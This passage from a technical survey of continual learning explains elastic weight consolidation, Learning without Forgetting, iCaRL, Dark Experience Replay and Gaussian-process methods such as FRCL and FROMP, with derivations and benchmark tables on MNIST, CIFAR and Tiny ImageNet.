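The importance $F_i$ measures how strongly the network's log-probabilities respond to a small change in weight $i$, averaged over the old inputs. It is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, whose off-diagonal entries describe how pairs of weights act together.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from Bayes' rule. If the data for the two tasks are independent, then

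$$\log p(w\mid D_A,D_B)=\log p(D_B\mid w)+\log p(w\mid D_A)-\log p(D_B).$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B, and the last does not depend on the weights. Task A's data therefore affects the choice of weights only through $p(w\mid D_A)$, the probability of each setting of the weights given that data. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a deep network, so EWC replaces it with a Gaussian centred on $w_A$ and uses $F_i$ as the inverse of the variance of weight $i$. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic in the weights, which gives the penalty.

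The original experiments are now mainly of historical interest. On Permuted MNIST, an equal penalty on all weights slowed the forgetting of the first task but left the network unable to learn the second properly. EWC allowed it to learn both. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained agents on sequences of ten Atari games, scoring each game up to a maximum of 1 for human-level play. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 out of 10, while agents with EWC learned several games. Those agents also kept a short-term replay buffer and a few specific weights for each game, so the Atari result came from a larger system than the penalty alone.

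### EWC as an approximation to function-space distance

The same penalty follows from trying to preserve outputs, and this second derivation makes it easier to see what EWC leaves out. Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, describe EWC and several related methods as second-order approximations to function-space distance. Start with the average KL divergence between the old and new class probabilities over the old inputs:

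$$D(w)=\frac{1}{|D_A|}\sum_{x\in D_A}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{w_A}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_w(\cdot\mid x)\bigr).$$

At $w=w_A$ the two networks agree, so $D$ is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. The first term that survives in a Taylor expansion is the quadratic one. With $\delta=w-w_A$,

$$D(w_A+\delta)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta .$$

The matrix $F$ contains the second derivatives of $D$ at $w_A$. Because the class probabilities always sum to one, these second derivatives equal an average of products of first derivatives:

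$$F=\frac{1}{|D_A|}\sum_{x\in D_A}\sum_y p_{w_A}(y\mid x)\,g_{x,y}\,g_{x,y}^\top ,\qquad g_{x,y}=\nabla_w\log p_w(y\mid x)\big|_{w_A}.$$

This is the Fisher matrix. For a network with a million weights it would have a trillion entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal:

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta\;\approx\;\tfrac12\sum_i F_{ii}\,\delta_i^2 .$$

EWC can therefore use every old example when it computes $F$, but it still loses information because it assumes that the weights stay close to $w_A$ and ignores interactions between them.

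The two-weight model shows the effect of keeping only the diagonal. With squared differences in place of the KL divergence, half the squared change in the output at A is $\tfrac12(\delta_1+\delta_2)^2$, so every entry of the matrix is 1. A step of (0.1, 0.1) raises the output at A by 0.2, while a step of (0.1, −0.1) has the same length but leaves the output unchanged because the two movements cancel. The full quadratic gives 0.02 for the first step and 0 for the second. The diagonal version drops the cross term $\delta_1\delta_2$ and gives 0.01 for both. With $\lambda=1$, EWC therefore ends at the weights (0.5, 1), as the plain weight penalty did in the previous section, although (0, 2) would fit both inputs.

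However, restoring the missing entries is not enough for deep networks. Dhawan and colleagues found several cases in which even the exact second-order approximation gave poor accuracy and considerable forgetting. The Jacobians change as the weights move far from $w_A$, so a quadratic built at $w_A$ no longer describes the outputs.

### How well EWC works depends on how one computes it

Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not fully explain how they computed the importance of each weight, and programmers have since done it in different ways. Van de Ven (2025) compared five of these in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*. The exact calculation takes a separate gradient for every possible class of every old example, squares it, and multiplies the square by the probability the network gives that class. A popular shortcut in software libraries takes only the gradient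 for the correct class, adds these gradients over a batch, and squares the sum. Gradients with opposite signs cancel before the squaring, so a weight that matters to many examples can appear unimportant.

On Split CIFAR-10 with separate heads, the network scored 69.5% without protection, 83.4% with the batch shortcut and 84.9% with the exact calculation. The exact calculation on only 500 examples per task gave 84.6% and took no longer than the shortcut. On Split MNIST, all the variants scored about 99%, but the best penalty strength for the shortcut was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact version. A researcher who copies the penalty strength from one paper and the code from another may therefore test a badly tuned EWC. Van de Ven suspects that many published EWC results could be better.

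Weight penalties fail with a shared head, and poor computation of the penalty does not explain why. In the experiments of *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, EWC scored 19.5% on class-incremental Split CIFAR-10, and unprotected training scored 19.6%. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) tested weight penalties on a frozen, pretrained network, which supplied good features from the start, and they still failed in class-incremental learning. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a corrected version of EWC, which is competitive with some recent methods on CIFAR-100 when the learner may store no old examples. The paper does not claim that this version is the best.

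### Learning without Forgetting

EWC keeps a summary of the weights' importance, whereas *Learning without Forgetting* (LwF) compares outputs directly. Li and Hoiem (2016) designed LwF to add new classes to an image classifier whose original training data was no longer available. Each task has its own output head on top of shared layers. Before training on the new task, they run all the new images through the old network and record the probabilities from its old head. The network is then trained to predict the new labels and, through its old head, to reproduce the recorded probabilities on the same images.

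If $q_k(x)$ is a recorded probability and $p_k(x)$ the current one, the objective is

$$L_B(w)-\lambda\sum_{x\in D_B}\sum_k \tilde q_k(x)\,\log\tilde p_k(x),\qquad \tilde p_k=\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

with $\tilde q_k$ defined in the same way. The sum over $k$ differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that does not depend on the new weights, so this is distillation from the old network to the new one. The number $T$, called the temperature, gives small probabilities more influence. Li and Hoiem used $T=2$, which turns probabilities of 90% and 10% into 75% and 25%. They found that other measures of difference worked almost as well.

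The objective sums only over $D_B$, which contains none of the old inputs, so the old head's outputs on old images could change freely as long as it gave the recorded answers on new ones. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that new images may be a poor sample of the old task's inputs, and their results suggest how much this matters. They started with AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories with about 57% accuracy. They then added one new task at a time. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet afterwards.

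| New task | Fine-tuning (%) | LwF (%) | Joint training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 55.3 | 56.2 | 56.9 |
| Indoor scenes | 53.9 | 55.9 | 56.4 |
| Bird species | 50.9 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 47.0 | 49.8 | 57.0 |

LwF avoided between a half and two-thirds of the loss from fine-tuning when the new task used photographs, but little more than a quarter when it used handwritten digits. The network could hold both tasks, since joint training with the digits lost almost nothing. LwF did worse with digits because they were poor inputs for checking a function that classifies photographs.

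All the networks in the table also had a warm-up phase that trained only the new head. Without it, fine-tuning on birds lowered ImageNet accuracy to 42.5%, compared with 53.5% for LwF. The results also depended on the network. With VGG, which is deeper than AlexNet, learning the birds lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 8 points under LwF and by almost nothing under joint training.

Li and Hoiem also tried keeping the shared weights near their old values with an equal penalty on each. LwF balanced the old and new tasks better, which they attribute to the way many small changes in weights can add up to a large change in outputs. But over a series of new tasks, LwF fell behind joint training on the original task. LwF records fresh targets from the current network before each new task, so the targets include any drift that has already occurred.

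These AlexNet results are also historical, and they come from the easier setting in which each task has its own head. On class-incremental Split CIFAR-10, *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* reports 19.6% for LwF, no better than unprotected training. Li and Hoiem themselves suggested keeping a set of unlabelled images to represent the earlier tasks, so that the check would apply to inputs where the old function matters.

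### Stored exemplars and distillation in iCaRL

*iCaRL* (2016) combined distillation with a small store of old images for class-incremental learning. As *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning* (2018) explains, the user fixes a total memory budget, and a procedure called herding chooses which images of each class to keep. Herding adds images one at a time, each time picking the one that brings the average features of the chosen images closest to the class average. When new classes arrive, the network trains on the new and stored images together. One loss uses the true labels, and another keeps the scores for old classes close to those of a copy of the network made just before the new training.

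iCaRL classifies a test image by comparing its features with the average features of each class's stored examples and picking the nearest class, rather than by using the output scores. This avoids relying on a final layer that may favour recent classes, but the class averages depend on the few images in memory. With a fixed memory size, each class has fewer stored images as the number of classes grows.

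### A penalty on outputs at stored examples

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, reduced the idea to its simplest form and also examined the assumption behind weight penalties. They define the distance between two networks $f$ and $g$ as

$$\|f-g\|=\Bigl(\mathbb E_x\,|f(x)-g(x)|^2\Bigr)^{1/2},$$

where the average is over the distribution of inputs. They compared this distance with the distance between the weights while a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The relation kept changing. Early in training, a given movement in the weights produced a larger change in the outputs than it did later. From one epoch (one pass through the data) to the next, the two distances were even negatively correlated for most of the run, so epochs with more movement in the weights tended to have less in the outputs.

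They also trained the same network from three random starting points. The weights began far apart and moved further apart, but the functions began almost the same and at first followed nearly the same path. They began so close because an untrained network makes much the same vague predictions whatever its weights are. Distance in weight space therefore does not reliably show what the network has learned or lost.

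Computing the function distance exactly would take every possible input, so Benjamin and colleagues estimated it from samples:

$$\|f-g\|^2\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|^2 .$$

The error of such an average falls with the square root of the number of examples, so quadrupling the examples roughly halves it. A few hundred were enough to estimate the distance to within a few per cent, but the estimate was less stable and needed more examples when the networks were close to their starting point.

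This finding is encouraging for subset-based methods, but it concerns measurement, and Benjamin and colleagues checked the estimate using examples that had played no part in training. When a penalty uses stored examples, the network trains on them repeatedly and may overfit to them, keeping its outputs steady on those examples while its outputs on other inputs drift. The average change can also be small even when outputs change greatly on a few inputs.

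For continual learning, they kept 1,024 examples, divided equally among the past tasks, with the network's outputs on each at the end of its own task. The loss on the new task gains the term

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|f_w-f_{w_A}\|,$$

estimated on the memory. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on eight versions of Permuted MNIST and followed its accuracy on the first. Unprotected training forgot that task almost completely. The output penalty preserved it better than retraining on the same 1,024 examples with their labels, and better than EWC. Synaptic Intelligence did better still. This is the weight penalty of Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, which estimates each weight's importance from its contribution to lowering the loss during training.

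Saving examples does not necessarily take more memory than protecting weights. For this network, EWC stores a copy of the old weights and an importance value for each, or 1,148,820 numbers. The same number of values could store 1,465 MNIST images.

The ranking deserves little trust because Benjamin and colleagues searched for the best strength of their own penalty but took the settings for EWC and Synaptic Intelligence from earlier papers, a practice van de Ven later warned against. They also plotted only the first task, so the figures do not show how well each method learned the later ones. In 2020, *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* reran the methods on 20 permuted tasks and found EWC well ahead of Synaptic Intelligence, at 75.8% against 65.9%. The output penalty reached 74.8% with 200 stored examples, slightly below EWC, and 83.2% with 500, above both weight penalties.

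### Dark Experience Replay

Benjamin and colleagues recorded outputs at the end of each task, which requires knowing when a task ends. Dark Experience Replay (DER), the method that *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* introduced in 2020, removes this requirement. Whenever an example enters the memory, DER stores the scores $z$ that the network gives it at that moment. These scores, the outputs before the softmax, have the technical name logits. The network then minimises

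$$L_t(w)+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{(x,z)\sim M}\,\|z-f_w(x)\|^2 ,$$

where $M$ is the memory and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At each step a small random batch from the memory supplies an estimate of the average.

DER compares logits because the softmax gives confident outputs nearly the same probabilities even when their logits differ. For example, logits of 10, 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 99.96%, 0.03% and 0.005%. The network ranked the second class above the third, but a penalty on the probabilities would barely reflect that difference.

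To choose what to store without knowing how long the stream of data will be, DER uses reservoir sampling. The first $m$ examples fill the memory. When example number $n$ arrives, it enters with probability $m/n$ and replaces a stored example picked at random. Every example seen so far then has the same chance of being in memory. To see why, suppose this was true after $n-1$ examples, when each had a chance of $m/(n-1)$. A particular stored example is pushed out with probability $(m/n)\cdot(1/m)=1/n$, so its chance becomes

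$$\frac{m}{n-1}\Bigl(1-\frac1n\Bigr)=\frac{m}{n}.$$

Reservoir sampling has a cost. Some stored logits come from a half-trained network, and those recorded just after a sudden change of task may lean heavily towards the earlier classes. DER++ therefore keeps the labels too and adds ordinary replay:

$$L_t(w)+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{(x,z)\sim M}\|z-f_w(x)\|^2+\beta\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim M}\,\ell\bigl(y,f_w(x)\bigr),$$

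where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. During training on photographs, both methods also crop and flip the stored images at random. The recorded logits thus apply to slight variations of each image as well as to the image itself.

The next table shows the final class-incremental accuracy by memory size. Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes were split into ten tasks of 20. Joint training reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10 and 60.0% on Tiny ImageNet, while training without protection against forgetting reached 19.6% and 7.9%.

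| Dataset | Stored examples | Replay (%) | Benjamin and colleagues (%) | DER (%) | DER++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 200 | 44.8 | 30.9 | 61.9 | 64.9 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 500 | 57.7 | 28.7 | 70.5 | 72.7 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 5,120 | 82.5 | 19.7 | 83.8 | 85.2 |
| Split Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| Split Tiny ImageNet | 500 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 17.8 | 19.4 |
| Split Tiny ImageNet | 5,120 | 27.4 | 29.0 | 36.7 | 39.0 |

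On CIFAR-10, DER++ led replay by 20 points with 200 stored examples but by less than three with 5,120. On Tiny ImageNet, its lead grew with memory size, from under three points to nearly 12. The number of images per class may explain the difference. On Tiny ImageNet, 200 examples provide only one image per class, too few for either method. Stored logits help a great deal with about 20 to 50 images per class, but labels alone do almost as well with over 500, as in the largest CIFAR-10 memory.

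The output penalty of Benjamin and colleagues does badly on CIFAR-10, and gets worse as the memory grows. It stores old examples and outputs as DER does, so storing outputs is not enough for good results. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* links the failure to sharp minima, where a small change in the weights greatly raises the loss. Another possible reason is the softmax. If the penalty compares probabilities, as Benjamin and colleagues did when they measured distances, a confidently wrong network receives almost no gradient to correct it. No experiment separated these explanations.

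Most of the differences disappear when each task has its own output head. On CIFAR-10 with 5,120 stored examples, plain replay scored 97.0%, DER++ 96.1% and DER 95.4%. The relations between classes of different tasks matter less when the network never has to choose between them. The gap also shrank with more stored examples on a stream of slowly rotating digits, a test with no clear task boundaries. DER scored six points higher than plain replay with 200 stored examples and less than one point higher with 1,000.

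### The same baselines in 2026

Replay and iCaRL still serve as baselines. In *IDER*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran both in class-incremental learning, repeating each experiment five times.

| Dataset | Stored examples | Replay (%) | iCaRL (%) | Joint training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 44.5 | 58.4 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 23.4 | 46.8 | 71.2 |
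| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 40.5 | 52.5 | 71.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 500 | 10.1 | 22.5 | 59.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4,000 | 25.1 | 26.4 | 59.5 |

The figures for replay are close to those of 2020, but iCaRL does far better than it did then. With 500 stored examples, *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* reported 47.6% for iCaRL on CIFAR-10 and 9.4% on Tiny ImageNet. The newer iCaRL result on Tiny ImageNet is above the 19.4% that DER++ scored in 2020. The two papers used different code and settings, so this does not prove that iCaRL is the better method, but it makes the 2020 ranking of iCaRL and DER++ less certain for very small memories. DER++ still beats plain replay in the 2026 shared-head results of Hidekel and Raviv.

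The gap to joint training remains wide, and part of it seems to come from imbalance. In *DLER*, Lin, Feng and Lee (2026) study learners that see each new example only once. Current examples far outnumber the stored ones of any old class, so the network becomes biased towards current classes. A class score has the form $\|w_c\|\,\|h\|\cos(w_c,h)+b_c$, where $h$ is the image's features, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the final-layer weights and offset for class $c$. They found that the angle between $w_c$ and $h$ adapts quickly to new classes but is prone to this bias, while the lengths $\|w_c\|$ and $\|h\|$ help to preserve old classes. Their method uses only the angle when training on new examples and the full score when replaying old ones.

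Liu and colleagues address the same bias with a form of distillation. They give the network a second input for a guess at the answer, feed the current network's answer into a frozen earlier copy, and penalise the difference between that answer and the copy's output. They report improvements of up to 26% over plain replay on CIFAR-10.

### Why stored outputs carry more information than labels

Suppose the memory holds an image of a handwritten 2 to which the old network gave 70% for a 2, 25% for a 3 and 5% for everything else. The label records only that it is a 2. The classification loss on this image is $-\log p_2$, which depends only on the probability of a 2. A new network that gives 70% to a 2 and 25% to a 7 has the same loss, although it has lost the resemblance to a 3. Training the new network to match the old network's stored output would penalise that change. With ten classes, each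 stored example supplies ten numbers to match, and the similarities between classes that they record apply to many other images.

*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* tested this by training new networks only on what each method had stored in memory by the end of training. Networks trained on DER's memory were more accurate than those trained on the memories from replay or from the method of Benjamin and colleagues, especially when the memory was small.

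Labels have the advantage of being correct. If the old network misclassified a stored image, distillation preserves the mistake, while replaying the image with its label corrects it. This may partly explain why DER++, which uses both methods, usually beats DER by a point or two.

Neither kind of target directly constrains the outputs on inputs outside the memory. Let $J_M$ be the Jacobian on the stored examples, and suppose the weights change by a small $\delta$ that leaves the stored outputs unchanged, so that $J_M\delta=0$. The outputs on an old input $u$ outside the memory change by about $J_u\delta$, which is certain to be zero only if every row of $J_u$ is a linear combination of rows of $J_M$. With 200 stored examples and ten classes, $J_M$ has 2,000 rows, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. Nearly all directions therefore leave the stored outputs unchanged, and the penalty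 does not stop movement in them from changing the outputs on $u$.

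## Gaussian-process priors over the network's function, 2019 to 2022

A Gaussian process expresses an assumption about how a network's outputs on different inputs are correlated. Without such an assumption, one cannot estimate how much the outputs on discarded inputs change while the stored outputs stay fixed. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers built three continual-learning methods on Gaussian processes, but each still compares outputs only at a small set of inputs.

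### A distribution over functions

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, defined by a mean function $m(x)$ and a covariance function, or kernel, $k(x,x')$. For any finite list of inputs, the outputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution with means $m(x_i)$ and covariances $k(x_i,x_j)$. The mean $m(x)$ is the best guess for the output at $x$, and the variance $k(x,x)$ measures the uncertainty in that output.

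Dividing $k(x,x')$ by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$. If the correlation is near 1, finding that the output at $x$ is higher than expected raises the estimate at $x'$ too. If it is zero, the output at $x$ is no guide to the output at $x'$. Suppose the mean is zero everywhere and one learns that the output at $z$ is exactly $y$. The distribution at another input $u$ then has

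$$\text{mean}=\frac{k(u,z)}{k(z,z)}\,y,\qquad \text{variance}=k(u,u)-\frac{k(u,z)^2}{k(z,z)} .$$

A linear model with uncertain weights is a Gaussian process. Let $f(x)=\phi(x)^\top w$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of features, and let the weights be independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $1/\delta$. Each output is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so the outputs are jointly Gaussian. Their mean is zero, and their covariance is

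$$k(x,x')=\mathbb E\bigl[\phi(x)^\top w\,w^\top\phi(x')\bigr]=\tfrac1\delta\,\phi(x)^\top\phi(x').$$

Two outputs are correlated because they depend on the same weights. In the two-weight model from the earlier sections, input A has features (1, 1) and input B has features (1, 0). With $\delta=1$, the outputs have variance 2 at A and 1 at B, and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is about 0.71. If the output at A is 2, the formula gives a mean of 1 at B, the same value the model predicted for B after learning A. Knowing the output at A also reduces the variance at B from 1 to 0.5.

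With $N$ noisy training examples, the weights again have a Gaussian distribution, called the posterior. Its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ satisfies

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(x_i)\,\Lambda\,\phi(x_i)^\top+\delta I,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the inverse of the noise variance. The outputs then form a Gaussian process with kernel $\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x')$, whose mean is the prediction of the best-fitting weights.

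In continual learning, the posterior from the old tasks can serve as a functional prior for the next one. This prior specifies which functions were plausible given the old data, and the learner looks for one of these that also fits the new data. Exact calculations with a Gaussian process generally require inverting a matrix with one row per training example, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. The usual remedy is to summarise the process by its outputs at a few chosen points, called inducing inputs.

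### FRCL: a Gaussian process on the last layer

Titsias, Schwarz and colleagues (2019) applied this to neural networks in *Functional Regularisation for Continual Learning with Gaussian Processes*. Their method, FRCL, treats only the last layer's weights as random. The lower layers, with weights $\theta$, compute the features $\phi_\theta(x)$. If the last-layer weights have variance 1, the kernel is $\phi_\theta(x)^\top\phi_\theta(x')$. Each task has its own last layer, and all tasks share the features.

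While a task is current, FRCL learns a Gaussian distribution over that task's last-layer weights, with mean $\mu_w$ and covariance $\Sigma_w$. This avoids the large matrix, because the number of weights in one output layer does not grow with the data. At the end of the task, the method picks $M$ training inputs $Z$ as inducing inputs and computes the distribution of the outputs there:

$$\mu_u=\Phi_Z\,\mu_w,\qquad S_u=\Phi_Z\,\Sigma_w\,\Phi_Z^\top ,$$

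where the rows of $\Phi_Z$ are the features of the inducing inputs. The memory holds $Z$, $\mu_u$ and $S_u$. For a later prediction at $x$, the mean is $k_{xZ}K_{ZZ}^{-1}\mu_u$, where $K_{ZZ}$ contains the kernel values between inducing inputs and $k_{xZ}$ those between $x$ and each inducing input.

Training on the next task changes the features and hence the kernel. For every earlier task, FRCL therefore adds the KL divergence between the stored distribution and the prior that the current features imply, which is a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $K_{ZZ}(\theta)$:

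$$\tfrac12\Bigl[\log\frac{|K_{ZZ}|}{|S_u|}-M+\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(K_{ZZ}^{-1}S_u\bigr)+\mu_u^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}\mu_u\Bigr].$$

The vertical bars denote determinants, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The penalty is large when the new features make the stored outputs improbable. With one inducing input, a stored mean of 2 and a stored variance of 0.5, it is smallest when the kernel value is $0.5+2^2=4.5$. A stored mean of −2 would give the same result, because the penalty depends on the mean only through its square. Pan and colleagues criticise FRCL on this point, since the penalty does not pull the current mean towards the old one. Their objection is weakened by the prediction formula, which returns the stored mean at an inducing input whatever the features are, so drift in the features can alter the mean predictions only at other inputs.

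FRCL chooses the inducing inputs to leave as little uncertainty as possible about the rest of the task's data. It looks for the set $Z$ that minimises

$$\sum_{x\in D}\bigl[k(x,x)-k_{xZ}K_{ZZ}^{-1}k_{Zx}\bigr].$$

Each term is the variance that remains at $x$ once the outputs at $Z$ are known. If A and B were old inputs in the two-weight model and only one could be kept, keeping A would leave a variance of 0.5 at B, while keeping B would leave a variance of 1 at A, so the criterion would keep A. It also avoids duplicates, because a near-copy of a stored input removes almost no further variance. With real data, searching through possible subsets is slow, and the gain over random selection is small. Pan and colleagues cite scores on Permuted MNIST, with 200 inputs per task, of 94.3% for this method and 94.2% for random selection. On Split MNIST, with 40 inputs per task, the scores were 97.8%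 and 97.1%, with a spread of 0.7 points between runs.

### Turning a whole network into a Gaussian process

The FRCL kernel covers only one layer, although training changes all of them. *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes* (Khan, Abedi and colleagues, 2019) showed how to obtain a kernel from all the weights of an ordinary trained network.

Suppose training has reached a minimum $w_*$ of the loss $\sum_i\ell_i(w)+\tfrac{\delta}{2}\|w\|^2$. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior over the weights with a Gaussian centred on $w_*$, whose inverse covariance is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For one example with Jacobian $J$, the chain rule gives

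$$\nabla^2\ell=J^\top\Lambda J+\sum_k r_k\,\nabla^2 f_k ,$$

where $r_k$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to output $k$, and $\Lambda$ now holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Computing $\nabla^2 f_k$ is expensive. The Gauss-Newton approximation drops the whole second term, which does little harm if the network fits its training data well, because every $r_k$ is then close to zero. What remains is

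$$\Sigma_*^{-1}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i^\top\Lambda_iJ_i+\delta I .$$

This has the same form as the equation for the linear model, with $J^\top$ in place of the features and a separate noise level for each example. Khan and colleagues prove that the approximate posterior of the network is exactly the posterior of such a linear model. The network therefore corresponds to a Gaussian process, whose kernel before any data is $\tfrac1\delta J(x)J(x')^\top$, the neural tangent kernel up to a constant factor. After training, the kernel is $J(x)\Sigma_*J(x')^\top$.

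The Jacobian products that measure interference between two inputs also measure how strongly the network's outputs for those inputs are correlated when the weights are uncertain. Earlier results linked networks to Gaussian processes only in the limit of infinitely wide layers, while this construction applies to networks of ordinary size.

### FROMP, step by step

Pan and colleagues used this conversion in Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past (FROMP). In the simplest case, with two classes, the network has one output $f$, and the probability of the positive class is $p=1/(1+e^{-f})$.

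When a task ends, FROMP makes one pass through the task's data to update a variance for each weight. The variances form a vector $v$, and with division element by element,

$$\frac{1}{v_t}=\frac{1}{v_{t-1}}+\sum_{i\in D_t}\mathrm{diag}\bigl(J_i^\top\Lambda_iJ_i\bigr).$$

The sum on the right is the diagonal Fisher information from elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Every example in the task therefore contributes to $v$, including those FROMP is about to discard.

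The next step is to choose what to store. In a linear model whose examples have different noise levels, the best weights minimise $\sum_i\Lambda_i(y_i-\phi_i^\top w)^2+\delta\|w\|^2$, so examples with a large $\Lambda_i$ contribute more to the answer. FROMP uses this number as its score. For the two-class loss, the second derivative with respect to $f$ is

$$\Lambda=p\,(1-p),$$

which is 0.25 when the network gives both classes the same probability and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. The method sorts the task's examples by $\Lambda$ and keeps the $M$ highest. These "memorable" examples lie near the boundary between the classes, and the MNIST digits it selects look harder to classify than the ones it ranks lowest. With more classes, the score is the trace of the matrix $\Lambda$, or $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$.

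Computing the score takes one run of each example through the network and no search over subsets. The score does not depend on the label, and it rates each example separately, so two nearly identical ambiguous digits would both score highly, even though the second adds little once the first is in memory. FRCL's criterion accounts for such overlap but requires a search over subsets.

Before training on the next task, FROMP runs all the stored examples through the network and records the probabilities $m_{t-1,s}$ for each earlier task $s$. It also computes a kernel matrix for each of these tasks, with entries

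$$K_{t-1,s}[i,j]=\Lambda_i\,J_i\,\mathrm{Diag}(v_{t-1})\,J_j^\top\,\Lambda_j .$$

The factors $\Lambda_i$ and $\Lambda_j$ convert changes in $f$ to changes in probability. The network then trains on the new task by minimising

$$N\bar\ell_t(w)+\frac{\tau}{2}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\bigl[m_{t,s}(w)-m_{t-1,s}\bigr]^\top K_{t-1,s}^{-1}\bigl[m_{t,s}(w)-m_{t-1,s}\bigr],$$

where $\bar\ell_t$ is the average loss over the task's $N$ examples, $m_{t,s}(w)$ contains the current probabilities on the stored examples, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adam, a standard training algorithm, can minimise this directly. The targets $m_{t-1,s}$ come from the most recent network, as in Learning without Forgetting, and not from the end of each task, as in the output penalty of Benjamin and colleagues.

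### The effect of the inverse kernel

If $K^{-1}$ were the identity matrix, the penalty would be the sum of squared output changes. For two stored examples whose outputs each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, that sum is 0.02 whether both outputs rise by 0.1 or one rises and the other falls by 0.1. With the inverse kernel, the penalty is about 0.011 for the shared rise and 0.2 for the opposite movements, or 19 times as much. Outputs that depend on nearly the same weights tend to move together, so a change that separates them is implausible given the old data. The penalty is also larger for changes to outputs with a small variance, which the old data determined more precisely.

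The penalty is closely related to EWC. Suppose the stored outputs are linear in the weights with Jacobian $J_M$, and they have changed by $\Delta$. Many weight changes $\delta$ could have produced this. Among them, the smallest value of the weight penalty $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is

$$\min_{J_M\delta=\Delta}\;\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta=\Delta^\top\bigl(J_M\Sigma J_M^\top\bigr)^{-1}\Delta=\Delta^\top K^{-1}\Delta .$$

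For a single earlier task, FROMP's penalty is thus the smallest EWC-style penalty among the weight changes that would produce the observed change in outputs. EWC penalises the actual weight change, including any part that doesn't affect the stored outputs. FROMP doesn't penalise that part, which gives the network more room to learn the new task but leaves the discarded examples with less protection.

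### The approximations behind the objective

Pan and colleagues derive the objective from a Bayesian one. Let $q(w)$ be a Gaussian distribution over the weights, and $q_{t-1}(w)$ the one from the previous task. The starting point is to choose $q$ to minimise

$$\mathbb E_q\Bigl[\tfrac{N}{\tau}\bar\ell_t(w)+\log q(w)\Bigr]-\mathbb E_q\bigl[\log q_{t-1}(w)\bigr].$$

The last term favours weights that were probable after the old tasks. FROMP replaces it with the corresponding term for the outputs at the stored examples, which, apart from a constant, is

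$$\tfrac12\Bigl[\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(K_{t-1}^{-1}K_t(w)\bigr)+\bigl(m_t(w)-m_{t-1}\bigr)^\top K_{t-1}^{-1}\bigl(m_t(w)-m_{t-1}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

This replacement is already an approximation, because the probability of a set of weights is not in general a function of a few outputs. Five more approximations make the calculation affordable:

- The old distribution enters only through its mean weights, although the derivation calls for samples from it.
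- Training ignores how $K_t(w)$ changes with the weights, which assumes that the Jacobians stay roughly constant.
- The kernel matrix is block-diagonal, with one block per earlier task, so the penalty omits all correlations between examples from different tasks.
- The network trains a single set of weights where the full method would repeatedly sample weights from $q$.
- The covariance matrix of the weights is diagonal, so each weight has a variance but no correlation with other weights.

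In problems with several classes, FROMP also uses a separate Gaussian process for each class and treats them as independent.

The assumption about the Jacobians is doubtful for the MNIST benchmarks, where Doan and colleagues found that the kernel kept changing from task to task. FROMP limits the resulting error by recomputing the kernel after each task, but it keeps the kernel fixed during a task. With the block-diagonal form, inversion time grows linearly with the number of tasks, instead of with the cube of that number as it would for the full matrix. Every training step must still process all the stored examples, so steps become slower as tasks accumulate.

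### Results on the MNIST benchmarks

Pan and colleagues tested FROMP on ten Permuted MNIST tasks with 200 stored examples per task, and on Split MNIST with 40 stored examples per task and separate heads. They also tested it without the kernel, with randomly chosen examples, and with both changes. Their comparison includes an improved version of variational continual learning (VCL) with randomly chosen stored examples. VCL is a weight-space method that carries a Gaussian distribution over the weights from task to task.

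| Method | Permuted MNIST (%) | Split MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 84 | 63.1 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 86 | 98.9 |
| Improved VCL with stored examples | 94.6 | 98.2 |
| FRCL | 94.3 | 97.8 |
| FROMP, random examples, no kernel | 87.9 | 98.5 |
| FROMP, chosen examples, no kernel | 94.6 | 98.7 |
| FROMP, random examples, with kernel | 94.6 | 99.0 |
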